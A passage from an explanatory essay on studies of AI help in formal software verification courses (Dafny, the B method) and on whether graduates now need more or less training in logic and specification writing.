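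Novices did better with AI help, while programmers with at least five years' experience did somewhat worse. The experienced programmers sent the model an average of 4.9 messages, compared with 25 for the others, perhaps because they could tell sooner whether a suggestion was good. With only 25 participants, Huang and colleagues did not attempt a detailed statistical analysis.

In the other experiment, students scored much higher with AI help. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (Carreira, Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 master's students in Porto who had just learned Dafny. Each student had 30 minutes for each of two problems, one with GPT-4.1 and one without. They averaged 17.4 points out of 20 with the model and 9.4 without it, a gain of 8 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 11.5). The paper also gives the gain as 5.04 points, which does not match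 its averages. All 14 students passed with the model, and five passed without it.

Each problem had two parts, and the model helped less when students had to write the specification themselves:

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write code for a given specification | 19.5 | 9.9 |
| Write both the specification and the code | 15.3 | 8.8 |

In the second task, students using AI scored about three points lower on the specification than on the code. Carreira and colleagues suggest that this is because most code online comes without specifications, so the model was trained on fewer of them. They recommend that companies using AI for verification concentrate human effort on specifications.

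The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Huang and colleagues' novices also benefited from AI. The studies used different models and languages as well as different participants, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results is due to the participants.

Neither experiment measured what students learned. One student in Porto wrote no code without AI, scored 19 with it, and still had little confidence in the solution. Another received a response that looked correct to the researchers, did not recognize that it was correct, and told the model to change it. A third solved both parts of a problem by pasting in the whole file with the instruction "solve this". A high score with AI help is therefore weak evidence that a student understands the proof.

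Carreira and colleagues also describe a before-and-after study of students learning the B method, the specification technique used on the Paris Metro. Access to ChatGPT did not make their specifications more correct, and students who relied on it less did better. This could mean reliance on AI hinders learning, but stronger students may have needed less help.

All these experiments used models that are now far out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do today. AI systems can now settle almost all routine verification conditions, and a current model would probably do very well on the Porto exercises, including the specifications. But better models may not help with the problem of the student who failed to recognize a correct answer, because people still have to decide whether to accept a model's answer.

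### Whether people now need more logic or less

One response to AI-written software is that people need to know more logic. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Khomh, 2025) reviewed earlier studies and found that functional bugs, where a program does the wrong thing, were among the most common types reported. To identify such a bug, a person needs some idea of what the program should do. If AI writes most of the code and the proofs, people will spend more time stating what they want and checking that a specification matches it.

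The opposite response is that machines will do this work too. AI systems already draft specifications under human guidance, and they can explain a formal statement in ordinary language. Most programmers never read the machine code a compiler produces, and perhaps they won't need to read formal specifications either.

The comparison with compilers is imperfect. A programming language has exact rules, so a compiler can be right or wrong about what a program means. English often leaves the meaning open. Suppose a manager tells an AI system that only the audit team may read the ledger during an audit. This could mean either of two rules:

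- During an audit, nobody outside the team may read the ledger. At other times the rule sets no limit.
- Only the team may ever read the ledger, and only during an audit.

An AI system could formalize both readings and use a solver to find a case where they differ. It might then ask the manager whether Ben, who is not on the team, may read the ledger in July, when there is no audit. The manager can answer without knowing any logic. For ambiguities like this one, better AI tools probably reduce the need for training.

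Missing requirements are harder to catch. If the manager has forgotten that deputies also need access, both formal rules will leave deputies out, and comparing the rules will not reveal the omission. The AI system may ask about deputies, and a good one often will, but it cannot know every arrangement that people in the company take for granted. Someone has to consider what the rule leaves out. Valmari and Halttunen's sorting example gives students practice in this, because each version of the specification looks complete until somebody thinks of a bad program that satisfies it.

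The case for teaching most graduates to carry out proofs by hand or memorize a proof assistant's syntax has therefore weakened, while the case for teaching them to state requirements precisely and look for gaps has held up better. A smaller group will still need to know logic in depth, including people who build verification tools and those who review specifications as long as the one behind the Signal proofs.

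Even the case for teaching specification rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. The experienced programmers in Huang and colleagues' study handled AI suggestions more efficiently, but their advantage may have come from years of programming. Too few of them knew formal verification for the researchers to examine its effect. Practice in testing or in interviewing users might teach people to find missing requirements as well as logic does.

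A university could test this at fairly low cost by randomly assigning half of a class to ten hours of writing specifications and the other half to ten hours of extra practice in testing. Some months later, both groups would use the same AI system to review a set of specifications, some with deliberate gaps, such as a sorting rule that doesn't require the output to contain the original elements. If the first group found clearly more of the gaps, departments would have much better evidence for teaching logic than ratings of how often people use it.
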